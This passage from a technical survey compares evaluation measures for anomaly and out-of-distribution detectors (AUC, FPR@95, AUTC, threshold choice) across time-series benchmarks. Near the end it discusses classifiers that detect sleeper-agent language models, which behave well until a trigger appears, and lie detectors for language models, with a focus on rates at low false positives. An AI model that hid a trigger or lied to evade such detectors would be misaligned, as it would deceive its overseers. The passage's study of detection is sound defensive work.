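- From its outputs: maximum softmax probability (MSP) treats a series as unfamiliar if the classifier gives no class a high probability. ODIN refines this, and the energy score uses the raw outputs before the network turns them into probabilities.
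- From its activations or gradients: ReACT, DICE and GradNorm work this way.
- From its internal features: these methods model where the ID classes lie in the layer just before the output, and measure how far a new series falls from them.

Deep feature modelling (DFM), a feature-based method, finds the few directions along which the training features of each ID class vary most. It projects a new feature vector f onto those directions, reconstructs it as f̂, and uses the distance between f and f̂ as the anomaly score. Gungor and colleagues also tried versions that replace this step with an isolation forest or a one-class SVM.

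The AUCs of individual methods appear only in charts. DFM, with either the projection or the one-class SVM, did better than the other methods on all three types of network tested, while ReACT and DICE gave unreliable scores. The convolutional network (ResNet) did slightly better on average than the Transformer, and the recurrent network (LSTM) did far worse than both.

Gungor and colleagues also trained the ResNet with a contrastive loss, which teaches it to give similar features to altered copies of the same data. The best alteration was magnitude warping, which multiplies a series by a smooth curve. It gave an AUC of 0.634, averaged over detection methods and a selection of datasets. Cutting a series into pieces and shuffling them gave 0.619. The choice of alteration mattered more on some datasets. On Libras, which records hand movements from Brazilian sign language, the average AUC was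 0.76 with magnitude warping and 0.61 with added noise. With magnitude warping, the contrastive loss improved AUC by 4.3% on average over the usual classification loss.

The averages include weak methods, so the best ones scored above 0.634. But *TS-OOD* reports only AUC and AUC-PR, so we can't tell how many OOD series any method would catch at an acceptable false-positive rate. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, a method with an AUC of 0.634 would catch 12% of OOD series at a 5% false-positive rate. The tests use equal numbers of ID and OOD series, which makes AUC-PR higher than it would be if OOD series were rarer.

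Some of the test sets are too small for a precise threshold measure. HandMovementDirection, a set of brain recordings, has 74 test series, so an even split leaves 37 in-distribution series. The threshold that accepts 95% of them depends on their two highest scores.

### Confidence in the wrong class

*TS-OOD*'s weak results for output-based scores fit an argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier learns only to tell the known classes apart, so its uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between them. That choice may be very easy for a series from a new class, and the uncertainty would then be low.

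Suppose a two-class classifier has log-odds of about 2 for a typical ID series, which gives the likelier class a probability of 0.88. If a new kind of series lies far out on one side of the boundary, with log-odds of 10, the likelier class gets a probability of 0.99995, so MSP ranks the new series as more familiar than the typical one. Lunardi and colleagues found an extreme case of this reversed ranking on one group of multivariate audio data, where MSP had an AUC of 0.148.

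The paper also criticises feature-based methods, because training does not require a network to keep information that doesn't help separate the known classes. Deep SVDD has a similar weakness when several classes are normal. Still, DFM's advantage in *TS-OOD* suggests that the features contain useful information that is lost in the outputs. DFM's AUC also correlated more strongly with the ResNet's accuracy on the ID classes (0.885) than MSP's did (0.491), so a network that has learned the known classes well seems to provide better features for recognising new ones.

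### Held-out classes without labels

Sánchez-Ferrera, Mori and colleagues (2025) also held out classes in *NeuCoReClass AD*, but their detectors did not use class labels. They used 20 datasets and the two designs of Qiu and colleagues, which treat either one class or all but one as normal. When one class was normal, Deep SVDD had the highest average AUC of the 12 detectors, at 0.736. When all but one were normal, its average fell to 0.604, behind the new detector (0.666) and LOF (0.626).

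Ten of the 20 datasets have only two classes, so the two designs are identical for those datasets. On the other ten, the averages imply that Deep SVDD's AUC fell by about 0.18 and LOF's by about 0.10. This supports the earlier finding that mixed normal data are especially difficult for a detector with one centre.

The results for individual datasets are much less stable. On Epilepsy with one normal class, Deep SVDD averaged 0.972 here but only 0.576 in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. A different encoder may explain part of the gap. However, LOF, which has no encoder, also averaged higher here (0.748, compared with 0.561), so the preparation or splitting of the data probably matters too.

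Deep SVDD's AUC-PR fell even more between the two designs, from 0.817 to 0.382, but much of the drop reflects a lower share of anomalies. In a test with six equally common classes, 83% of series are anomalous when one class is normal, but only 17% are when five classes are normal.

### Near and far datasets

Lunardi and colleagues used all 158 datasets in two public archives, UCR for univariate series and UEA for multivariate ones. They took each dataset in turn as the ID dataset and drew the OOD series from the others. An OOD dataset is "near" if it is the same type as the ID dataset, such as when both contain heartbeat recordings (ECG), and "far" if it is a different type, such as audio when the ID dataset contains heartbeats. The results are averages over many pairs of datasets.

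A network needs inputs of a fixed shape, so Lunardi and colleagues stretch or compress every OOD series to the ID length by linear interpolation. If a series has too many channels, they keep only the first ones, and if it has too few, they repeat the existing ones. These steps can reveal which dataset a series came from. PenDigits, a set of pen movements, has 8 time points and two channels, while EthanolConcentration, a set of spectra, has 1,751 time points and three channels. Stretching a PenDigits series to that length turns each channel into seven straight lines of 250 steps, and the added third channel is a copy of the first. A detector could recognise such a series from these artefacts alone.

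Even without resampling, datasets differ in sensor, sampling rate, noise and preprocessing. Classes from one dataset usually share all of these, so a detector has to recognise the difference between the classes. Gungor and colleagues therefore consider held-out classes the harder and more realistic test. Lunardi and colleagues object that real changes often involve the sensor or the population as well, and that splitting a dataset by class omits such changes.

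Which test is more realistic depends on the use. A new fault on a pump with a fixed sensor resembles a held-out class. For a wearable-device classifier, data from another manufacturer's device is closer to a near-OOD dataset, though probably without such obvious traces of resampling. The difference between the two benchmarks' average AUCs doesn't measure how much harder held-out classes are, because the benchmarks also use different networks and detection methods.

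Some near-OOD pairs may be impossible to separate. InsectEPGRegularTrain and InsectEPGSmallTrain, the only two univariate datasets of their type, both have 249 test series of 601 points. They appear to contain the same insect recordings with training sets of different sizes. If so, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of about 0.5 on that pair, which would slightly lower every method's near-OOD average.

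### How HyperTF works

The detector that Lunardi and colleagues propose, HyperTF, trains two encoders on labelled ID series. One reads the series over time, and the other reads the strength of each frequency in it. Each encoder maps the series to a vector z of length 1, which is a point on a sphere in many dimensions. Every class c has a learned direction μ_c on the same sphere. For a series of class y, each encoder minimises

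−μ_y·z / τ + log Σ_c exp(μ_c·z / τ)

where τ is 0.025. This moves z towards its own class direction and away from the others. A further term, 1 − z_t·z_f, encourages the time vector z_t and frequency vector z_f of the same series to agree.

After training, the main score is the Mahalanobis distance between the combined vector and the mean of an ID class. This distance gives more weight to directions in which ID series vary little. Lunardi and colleagues use a version called Mahalanobis++, which rescales the vectors to length 1 before estimating this variation.

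The choice of score can matter more than the training. In the multivariate near-OOD tests, a HyperTF network had an AUC of 0.982 with Mahalanobis++ but only 0.469 with MSP.

### Two meanings of a 95% operating point

Lunardi and colleagues report FPR@95 alongside each AUC, with in-distribution (ID) data as the positive class. Their figure is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) data the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of ID data. It differs from FPR@95 with OOD as the positive class, which is the share of ID data wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD data.

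Both definitions are still in use. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat ID as positive, while *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ID samples misclassified as OOD.

The two measures agree if ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. Otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose the ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD scores mean 5.2 and standard deviation 3. AUC is again 0.95. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID series misses 12% of OOD series, but a threshold that catches 95% of OOD series flags 39% of ID series. A paper could report either 12% or 39% as "FPR95" for the same detector.

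A user can set only the first threshold before deployment. To do so, they can hold out 200 normal series, score them, and place the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. About 5% of future normal series should then score above it, as long as normal data do not change. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of OOD series requires a sample of those series, and the user does not know what kind will appear.

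A sample of one kind of OOD data may be a poor guide to another. In the earlier example with equal spreads and an AUC of 0.95, the OOD items have a mean score of 2.326, and a threshold of 0.681 catches 95% of them. If another kind of OOD item has a mean score of 1.5, the same threshold catches only 79%, and the false-positive rate stays at 25%.

### Higher AUC, more misses

Each cell below gives AUC, followed by the share of OOD series missed at a 5% false-positive rate. MSP and Mahalanobis use an ordinary classifier. Center Loss also pulls the features of each class together, SimCLR+CE adds a contrastive loss, and KNN+ and SSD+ use a contrastive loss with class labels. CIDER, like HyperTF, learns class directions on a sphere.

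| Method | UCR near | UCR far, motion | UEA near | UEA far, ECG | UEA far, spectroscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.545 / 67.0% | 0.422 / 78.5% | 0.552 / 62.5% | 0.322 / 81.6% | 0.390 / 61.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.919 / 15.8% | 0.849 / 23.4% | 0.876 / 18.2% | 0.912 / 12.1% | 0.923 / 7.8% |
| Center Loss | 0.927 / 14.4% | 0.855 / 22.9% | 0.892 / 15.1% | 0.951 / 6.9% | 0.962 / 3.9% |
| SimCLR+CE | 0.914 / 18.4% | 0.889 / 23.9% | 0.904 / 18.6% | 0.947 / 11.9% | 0.899 / 10.9% |
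| KNN+ | 0.931 / 14.5% | 0.938 / 14.5% | 0.916 / 12.3% | 0.965 / 7.3% | 0.547 / 45.9% |
| SSD+ | 0.938 / 12.9% | 0.920 / 15.1% | 0.934 / 10.0% | 0.969 / 7.2% | 0.922 / 7.9% |
| CIDER | 0.928 / 15.4% | 0.932 / 16.2% | 0.927 / 13.8% | 0.922 / 13.0% | 0.914 / 9.2% |
| HyperTF | 0.939 / 12.9% | 0.939 / 13.5% | 0.978 / 6.1% | 0.952 / 10.9% | 0.998 / 0.3% |

HyperTF has the best figures in most columns. Its lead over SSD+ is negligible on univariate near-OOD data but large on multivariate near-OOD data, where it misses 6.1% of OOD series. Even there, if 1% of incoming series were OOD, about five in six of its alarms at this threshold would be false.

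On univariate motion data, SimCLR+CE has a higher AUC than Mahalanobis (0.889 against 0.849) but misses slightly more OOD series at the threshold that flags 5% of ID series. Its AUC is higher because it ranks the series it misses higher relative to ID series. Since every detected series outranks at least 95% of ID series, the published figures imply that a series missed by SimCLR+CE outranks between 53% and 69% of them on average, compared with 35% to 52% for Mahalanobis. This doesn't help someone using the 5% threshold, because those series are still below it.

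The published table gives no standard deviations, so the gap of half a percentage point in misses could be chance. The disagreement is larger on multivariate ECG data, where HyperTF has a slightly higher AUC than Center Loss but misses 10.9% of OOD series, compared with 6.9% for Center Loss. On multivariate near-OOD data, SimCLR+CE has a higher AUC than Center Loss but misses 18.6% of OOD series, compared with 15.1% for Center Loss.

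A design change can also look better or worse depending on the measure. In far-OOD tests on UEA, adding the frequency encoder and its agreement term to HyperTF lowered the AUC from 0.982 to 0.980 but cut misses from 3.6% to 3.0%.

KNN+ shows how averages can hide failures. Its AUC in the spectroscopy column is 0.547, close to chance, yet it detects 54% of OOD series at a 5% false-positive rate. Those detected series alone contribute at least 0.95 × 0.54 = 0.51 to the AUC, so the series it misses must score below nearly all ID series. This would happen if KNN+ separated some pairs of datasets almost perfectly but scored OOD series below ID series in others.

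Lunardi and colleagues also trained HyperTF with unlabelled auxiliary outliers. To keep the test fair, they trained with far-OOD datasets when testing on near-OOD data, and vice versa. On UEA, this reduced near-OOD misses from 6.1% to 4.9% but raised far-OOD misses from 3.3% to 4.2%. Mixing the outliers to make them more varied lowered far-OOD misses to 3.0%. Training on one kind of outlier can therefore help a detector catch another kind, but it does not always do so.

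### Faults in a simulated lander

Ranking and threshold measures also disagree when observations depend on an agent's own actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a reinforcement-learning agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. It fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes, then introduced nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 episodes of each. Every anomaly began at step 166 of an episode of up to 500 steps.

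An episode changes as the craft descends, so a detector's score can rise over time even if nothing goes wrong. One detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated late from early steps in normal episodes with an AUC of 0.812. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared scores during an anomaly with scores from normal episodes at the same time steps. With this comparison, the detector's average AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

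The results below are for the detector with the highest AUC on each anomaly. OOD is the positive class here, so the third column is the actual FPR at 95% TPR. The delay is the average number of steps before the first alarm, using a separate threshold set on normal data. If no alarm came, the delay was recorded as 334.

| Anomaly | AUC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift in observations | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
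| Scaled movement of the craft | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck engine control | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradually changing movement | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Altered response to one action | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The AUCs for scaled movement and a stuck control are almost equal, but catching 95% of the anomalous steps produces three times as many false alarms for the stuck control. Alarms take longer to trigger for scaled movement, however. The best detector for scaled movement was a model that predicts the craft's next state, and Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data. Many anomalous scores were higher than normal scores from the same time step but stayed below that threshold until late in the episode.

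A detector based on simple statistics of recent observations had a slightly lower AUC of 0.899 for scaled movement, but raised its first alarm after 27 steps on average. Its threshold was a high percentile of normal scores instead of the maximum, so the earlier alarm may come partly from the lower threshold. The figures come from one simulated environment and one trained agent, so the ranking of the detectors may not hold elsewhere.

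## Detectors with equal AUC and different score distributions

AUC measures how often an OOD item outscores an ID item, but not by how much. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2023) regard this as a serious weakness and propose AUTC, a measure that improves as the scores of ID and OOD data move further apart. Their tests use images, but the argument applies to any detector that outputs a score, including those for time series. A weakness of AUTC is that it depends on the units of the score.

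### Overlap and separation

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated nine detectors in three groups, with AUCs of 1, about 0.955 and about 0.847. Detectors in the same group have nearly identical AUCs but very different histograms of ID and OOD scores.

If some ID items score higher than some OOD items, the two histograms overlap and every threshold misclassifies some items. The detectors with an AUC of 1 have no overlap, so their AUC-PR is also 1 and their FPR at 95% TPR is 0. They can still differ in separation, which is how far apart the two groups of scores lie. One could put ID scores near 0 and OOD scores near 1, while another puts them at 0.49 and 0.51. Both would have the same AUC because, as Paplhám and colleagues point out, AUC depends on the scores only through the ROC curve.

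Someone who has to pick a threshold with little information can use almost any value for the first detector, but a slightly wrong threshold for the second could flag everything or nothing.

*DQE* (2026), which proposes a measure for anomalies in streams, makes a similar criticism. It plots the scores of two algorithms, one with concentrated peaks that stand out from normal data and one that responds over a broader range. The second has the higher AUC and AUC-PR, so it must rank labelled points above normal ones more often, perhaps because a broad response covers more of each labelled segment. An operator might still prefer the sharper peaks, but the difference in AUC comes from how the algorithms rank points, not from the height of their peaks.

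### Two error curves and their average

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues plot two error rates against the threshold to show how well a detector separates the scores. As the threshold rises, the false-positive rate falls from 1 to 0 and the miss rate (the share of OOD items the detector fails to flag, or 1 − TPR) rises from 0 to 1. The better the scores are separated, the wider the range of thresholds over which both rates are low.

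AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, is the mean of the areas under these two curves:

AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the miss-rate curve) / 2

The scores have to lie between 0 and 1, and a lower AUTC is better. The underlying idea is also used outside OOD detection. *Nearshore Underwater Target Detection Meets UAV-borne Hyperspectral Remote Sensing* (2025) reports the areas under the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, alongside the usual AUC.

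Here are two invented detectors, each with scores for four ID series and four OOD series:

| | ID scores | OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 1 |
| Detector B | 0, 0.40, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 1 |

Both rank the eight series in the same order. One pair out of 16 is in the wrong order, so both have an AUC of 15/16, or 0.94. Their error rates at a given threshold are very different:

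| Threshold | A: FPR | A: miss rate | B: FPR | B: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Detector A keeps both error rates at or below 25% at every threshold from 0.20 to 0.80. Detector B does so only from 0.42 to 0.52.

The areas are easy to calculate. An ID series with a score of 0.6 is a false positive at every threshold below 0.6, so it contributes 0.6 to the FPR area before division by the number of ID series. The area under the FPR curve is therefore the mean ID score. By the same reasoning, the area under the miss-rate curve is 1 minus the mean OOD score. This gives

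AUTC = (mean ID score + 1 − mean OOD score) / 2

A has means of 0.225 and 0.80 and an AUTC of 0.21. B has means of 0.33 and 0.6375 and an AUTC of 0.35. AUTC therefore ranks A above B, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues intended.

### ODIN and SNGP

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as ID data. ODIN, which also appeared in the *TS-OOD* tests, rescales a classifier's outputs and slightly alters each input before measuring the classifier's confidence. SNGP changes the network so that its confidence falls as inputs get further from the training data.

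With photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD data, ODIN had an AUC of 0.899. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ID images, it missed 50.9% of the OOD images. If ID and OOD scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUC would give a miss rate of about 44%, so most of these misses are expected at an AUC of 0.9.

On tinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, AUTC and the error rate at a threshold disagree about which detector is better:

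| Detector | AUTC (lower is better) | Share of OOD images missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.336 | 4.3% |
| SNGP | 0.264 | 14.1% |

SNGP has the better AUTC but misses more than three times as many OOD images as ODIN. A user who can accept false alarms on 5% of normal images should choose ODIN, so choosing by AUTC would give that user the wrong detector. By the formula above, the mean OOD score was about 0.33 above the mean ID score for ODIN and about 0.47 above it for SNGP. Despite this wider gap, more of SNGP's OOD images scored below the top 5% of ID images.

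### What AUTC leaves out

AUTC depends only on the mean ID score and the mean OOD score, so it doesn't directly measure how much the two score distributions overlap. Suppose one detector gives every ID series a score of 0.3 and every OOD series 0.6. Another gives half the ID series 0 and half 0.6, and half the OOD series 0.2 and half 1. Both detectors have means of 0.3 and 0.6, and therefore an AUTC of 0.35. But the first separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1, while the second has an AUC of only 0.75.

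Twelve years before AUTC, *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) derived the same formula as the expected loss for a user who picks a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and knows nothing about how common or serious each kind of error is. The formulas match exactly if ID is the paper's class 0 and OOD its class 1. The paper calls this result a baseline for choosing thresholds randomly and independently of the model. AUTC is therefore a sensible measure for users who pick thresholds blindly, but few users need to pick them that way.

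Their paper also compares two classifiers under other ways of choosing a threshold. Model A ranks examples better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B. The losses below are averages over a range of relative weights for the two kinds of error.

| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the relative cost of the errors | 0.328 | 0.231 |
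| So that the share of cases in one class matches that relative cost | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B is better for a user who takes its scores at face value. Model A is better for a user who sets the threshold by the share of cases to put in each class, and this combination has the lowest loss in the table. This third rule uses only the order of the scores, so their poor scaling in A doesn't matter. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that the measure has to match how the user will set the threshold, and they show that AUC matches the third rule.

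### Changing AUTC without changing the detector

Detector B is detector A with its scores rescaled, so each can produce the same decisions as the other at a different threshold. For example, A with a threshold of 0.35 raises the same alarms as B with a threshold of 0.45. The rescaling leaves AUC unchanged but raises AUTC from 0.21 to 0.35.

The rescaling can also favour a detector. Suppose a researcher finds the threshold that flags 5% of ID data, then applies a steep increasing function that moves scores below it close to 0 and scores above it close to 1, without changing their order. The mean ID score is now about 0.05 and the mean OOD score is about equal to the true-positive rate, so AUTC is roughly the average of the two error rates at that threshold. On tinyImageNet, this would reduce ODIN's AUTC from 0.336 to about 0.05 and SNGP's from 0.264 to about 0.10, giving ODIN the better AUTC.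 A researcher needs only ID data to find the threshold, so they could lower AUTC this way without any OOD images and without improving the detector.

AUTC averages the error rates over thresholds evenly spaced on the score's own scale, so stretching one part of the scale gives the thresholds in that part more weight. This makes AUTC especially hard to interpret for scores with no natural unit, such as the squared distance in Deep SVDD or the weighted error in Anomaly Transformer.

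Such scores also have no fixed upper limit, so calculating AUTC requires rescaling them first. In the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* subtracts the lowest test score and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. This removes the effect of multiplying all scores by a constant, but it makes the result depend on those two scores.

If the highest OOD score for detector A were 10 instead of 1, the code would divide all the other scores by 10. The mean ID score would fall to 0.0225 and the mean OOD score to 0.305, and AUTC would rise from 0.21 to 0.36, although the only change is a higher score for an anomaly that the detector already ranked first. A sensor fault that produces one very large reading could have the same effect on a time-series benchmark, and a detector with a perfect AUC could have an AUTC close to 0.5.

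### When a wide gap helps

Separation is still useful if the user has to set a threshold in score units without seeing how the detector scores normal data. A product might ship with a default threshold of 0.5, or a plant might copy a threshold from one machine to another. Detector A would work with a much larger error in the threshold than detector B would.

The advantage mostly disappears if the user sets the threshold from a sample of normal scores, for instance at their 95th percentile. If B's scores are a rescaled version of A's, the threshold rescales with them, and both detectors raise the same alarms on new data. A small sample makes the threshold less accurate, but equally so for both detectors.

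Normal data can also drift, as when a sensor ages or a factory changes its materials. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* warns that changes in operating conditions can alter the distribution of scores and make a fixed threshold unreliable, even if the detector normalises its inputs. A wide gap between normal and anomalous scores may then prevent false alarms, depending on how the drift affects each detector.

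Suppose the threshold is 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, and drift raises all ID scores by 0.06. A's false-positive rate stays at 25%, but B's rises from 25% to 75%, because the scores of 0.40 and 0.42 rise to 0.46 and 0.48, above its threshold. If A and B are different networks that both respond to the drift this way, A's wider gap is a real advantage.

But if B merely rescales A's output, a change in the sensor that raises A's scores by 0.06 would raise B's by only 0.012, because B's scale between 0.40 and 0.50 is compressed by a factor of five compared with A's. B's scores of 0.40 and 0.42 would become 0.412 and 0.432, still below its threshold, so neither detector would raise a new alarm, and the gap would reflect only a difference in units.

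So the useful quantity is the width of the gap relative to how much normal scores vary between periods, machines or sites. AUTC doesn't measure that variation because it uses a single test set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for language models, tests this more directly by setting a threshold on one benign dataset and measuring the false-positive rate on another.

A gap between scores can also be an artefact of the score's formula. For example, the softmax seems to create one in Anomaly Transformer's validation scores. Such a gap makes it easy to place a threshold but is not evidence that the points above it are anomalies.

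### Other proposed measures

AUTC has had some influence on work with time series. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, cite it and agree that the choice of threshold is critical in practice. They studied current and voltage recordings from arc welding, with one type of joint as ID data and another as OOD data. However, they report a measure of their own, which compares how well a classifier predicts weld quality on ID and OOD data. With their settings, it simplifies to

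OOD score = 1 − F1 on OOD data / (1.5 × F1 on ID data)

The best method tested scored 0.35 (higher is better). The formula gives 0.33 if the classifier does equally well on both kinds of data, so 0.35 is hard to read as strong detection. The formula also lowers the score when the classifier works well on an unfamiliar joint, even though a manufacturer would presumably want it to.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to using OOD labels when the purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes, because the harm comes from misclassified images, whether or not they are familiar. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the classifier's error rate on the remaining items as the least trusted are removed step by step. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't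 affect it. But it requires a classifier whose answers can be right or wrong, and Deep SVDD and Anomaly Transformer have none. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label can be appropriate in anomaly detection.

Another option is to average over fewer thresholds. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) discuss a criticism from medicine that an average over all thresholds includes many that no doctor would use. They derive versions of the Brier score and log loss, two standard measures of probability forecasts, that cover only a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. These thresholds are probabilities at which a doctor would act, so they have a meaning outside the model, unlike a threshold on a squared distance. For anomaly detectors, a range of acceptable false-positive rates would work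 better, because a rate of 1% means the same thing for every detector.

### A forum post about rare events

A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, makes this kind of recommendation for classifiers that detect misaligned AI models. *PSA* asks researchers who present such a classifier to do two things:

- report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%
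- plot the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes

The advice comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reliably reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 and does no better than chance on everyone else is a serious breach, but its AUC is barely above 0.5. An attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone could have the same AUC and be much less dangerous.

The post responds to an Anthropic article about detecting sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. Nearly all the AUCs in that article are between about 0.97 and 0.99, which makes the classifiers hard to compare by AUC. The article also enlarges the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates below 5%. The post praises this but notes that readers still can't tell how the classifiers perform at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

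AUC is a poor guide at such low rates because false-positive rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the width of the ROC plot. Two classifiers could catch 99% and 80% of positives at that rate and still differ by less than 0.001 in AUC. A logarithmic horizontal axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. Neither of the post's recommendations depends on the units of the score, which is an advantage over AUTC.

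The same advice applies to sensor streams, where a false-positive rate of 1% can mean many false alarms a day. But measuring a rate of 0.1% takes thousands of normal examples. With only 1,000, that rate corresponds to a single false alarm, and many test sets of whole series are far smaller. Overlapping windows from a stream provide more examples, but they add less information than the same number of independent examples because neighbouring windows are so similar.

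A reply to the post agreed that classifiers for rare but important events need better standard measures. It included the article's main plot redrawn on logarithmic axes, and a table of true-positive rates at the three suggested false-positive rates.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, uses AUC as its main measure and also reports recall at a threshold of 0.5. AUC is a reasonable choice for the paper's main aim, which is to find out how a model represents different kinds of lies. But the results don't show how many lies a detector would catch if it could wrongly flag only one honest answer in 1,000. The paper acknowledges that deployed lie detectors need strict limits on false positives, because a false alarm penalises an honest model, and leaves measurements under such limits to future work.

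## Published architectures compared under one protocol

The studies of Deep SVDD and Anomaly Transformer described so far differ in their data preparation, software and scoring rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Uray, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection for Sparse and Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Latent SDEs*, made a fair comparison possible by running 14 published detectors and two versions of their own detector on the same data. Deep SVDD and Anomaly Transformer both ranked in the bottom half, behind methods as simple as measuring the distance to the nearest training data.

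### Sixteen detectors on six datasets

The new detector models the sensor readings as driven by a hidden state that follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which combines a predictable drift with random noise. A network learns the equation from normal data. Windows that are less likely under the learned model get higher anomaly scores.

Uray and colleagues trained every detector on normal data and, for methods that needed windows, cut the streams into non-overlapping windows of 100 points. They took the deep baselines from DeepOD and the classical ones from PyOD, with default settings. They computed F1 at the oracle threshold, the one that gave the best result on the test data.

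Each cell below gives AUC, AUC-PR and F1. The last column gives each detector's average rank among the 16 detectors, over the three measures and six datasets (the four shown plus MSL and SMAP). The SMD figures are averages over 28 machines, each with its own model.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | PSM | SMD | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent SDE | 0.823 / 0.708 / 0.749 | 0.548 / 0.206 / 0.261 | 0.772 / 0.539 / 0.599 | 0.827 / 0.409 / 0.469 | 4.7 |
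| kNN (distance to nearest neighbours) | 0.825 / 0.725 / 0.788 | 0.471 / 0.050 / 0.126 | 0.739 / 0.543 / 0.549 | 0.818 / 0.431 / 0.490 | 6.6 |
| USAD (paired autoencoders) | 0.829 / 0.734 / 0.768 | 0.490 / 0.051 / 0.130 | 0.618 / 0.402 / 0.463 | 0.861 / 0.379 / 0.495 | 7.4 |
| PCA (distance from a linear subspace) | 0.830 / 0.733 / 0.761 | 0.500 / 0.052 / 0.135 | 0.657 / 0.474 / 0.466 | 0.806 / 0.436 / 0.490 | 7.5 |
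| TranAD (Transformer, reconstruction) | 0.831 / 0.733 / 0.761 | 0.491 / 0.051 / 0.127 | 0.663 / 0.469 / 0.484 | 0.829 / 0.445 / 0.495 | 7.7 |
| COPOD (extremeness of each value) | 0.870 / 0.766 / 0.752 | 0.788 / 0.222 / 0.360 | 0.669 / 0.432 / 0.490 | 0.777 / 0.296 / 0.335 | 8.8 |
| COUTA (calibrated one-class network) | 0.783 / 0.509 / 0.595 | 0.445 / 0.069 / 0.133 | 0.707 / 0.460 / 0.519 | 0.821 / 0.438 / 0.489 | 9.8 |
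| Deep SVDD | 0.468 / 0.136 / 0.278 | 0.399 / 0.044 / 0.111 | 0.770 / 0.507 / 0.580 | 0.825 / 0.253 / 0.358 | 10.8 |
| TimesNet (network for periodic patterns) | 0.245 / 0.087 / 0.214 | 0.505 / 0.060 / 0.117 | 0.596 / 0.392 / 0.435 | 0.863 / 0.394 / 0.453 | 11.3 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.828 / 0.727 / 0.761 | 0.464 / 0.049 / 0.128 | 0.700 / 0.485 / 0.508 | 0.801 / 0.290 / 0.385 | 11.5 |

The latent SDE has the best mean rank, but Uray and colleagues used separate settings for it on each dataset and default settings for the baselines. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence than the ranking among the baselines. Only one baseline, a convolutional autoencoder called TcnED, ranked above kNN, and the margin was tiny.

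No detector did well on every dataset. Deep SVDD had the second-highest AUC on PSM and the lowest on WADI. Most detectors on WADI barely beat the F1 of 0.109 that comes from flagging every point, but COPOD reached 0.360 by checking only how extreme each reading is.

TimesNet's AUC of 0.245 on SWaT means it usually scored normal points higher than anomalous ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.755. Its F1 of 0.214 is the same as the F1 from flagging every point in the test set, so its best threshold was one that flagged everything.

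Anomaly Transformer's AUCs were far below those in the original paper. Uray and colleagues found 0.577 on MSL and 0.578 on SMAP, where the paper reported 0.981 and 0.994. On SWaT, its unadjusted F1 was 0.761, against 0.217 in Gim and Min's rerun of the original code, so DeepOD's version evidently behaves differently on that dataset. All three of its SWaT figures are within 0.01 of PCA's, and Kim and colleagues reached an F1 of about 0.78 there using only the magnitude of the input, so the score may mostly reflect large readings.

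A seventh dataset, QAPPD, records a machine that repeats a pick-and-place movement, and 4.9% of its test points are anomalous. LOF, which had the worst mean rank on the other six datasets, came first on all three measures here. Its AUC was 0.771, but its F1 was only 0.277 at the best possible threshold. Most of the other detectors stayed closer to their earlier positions. kNN came second, and Deep SVDD, TimesNet and Anomaly Transformer were again near the bottom.

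### Where the three measures disagree

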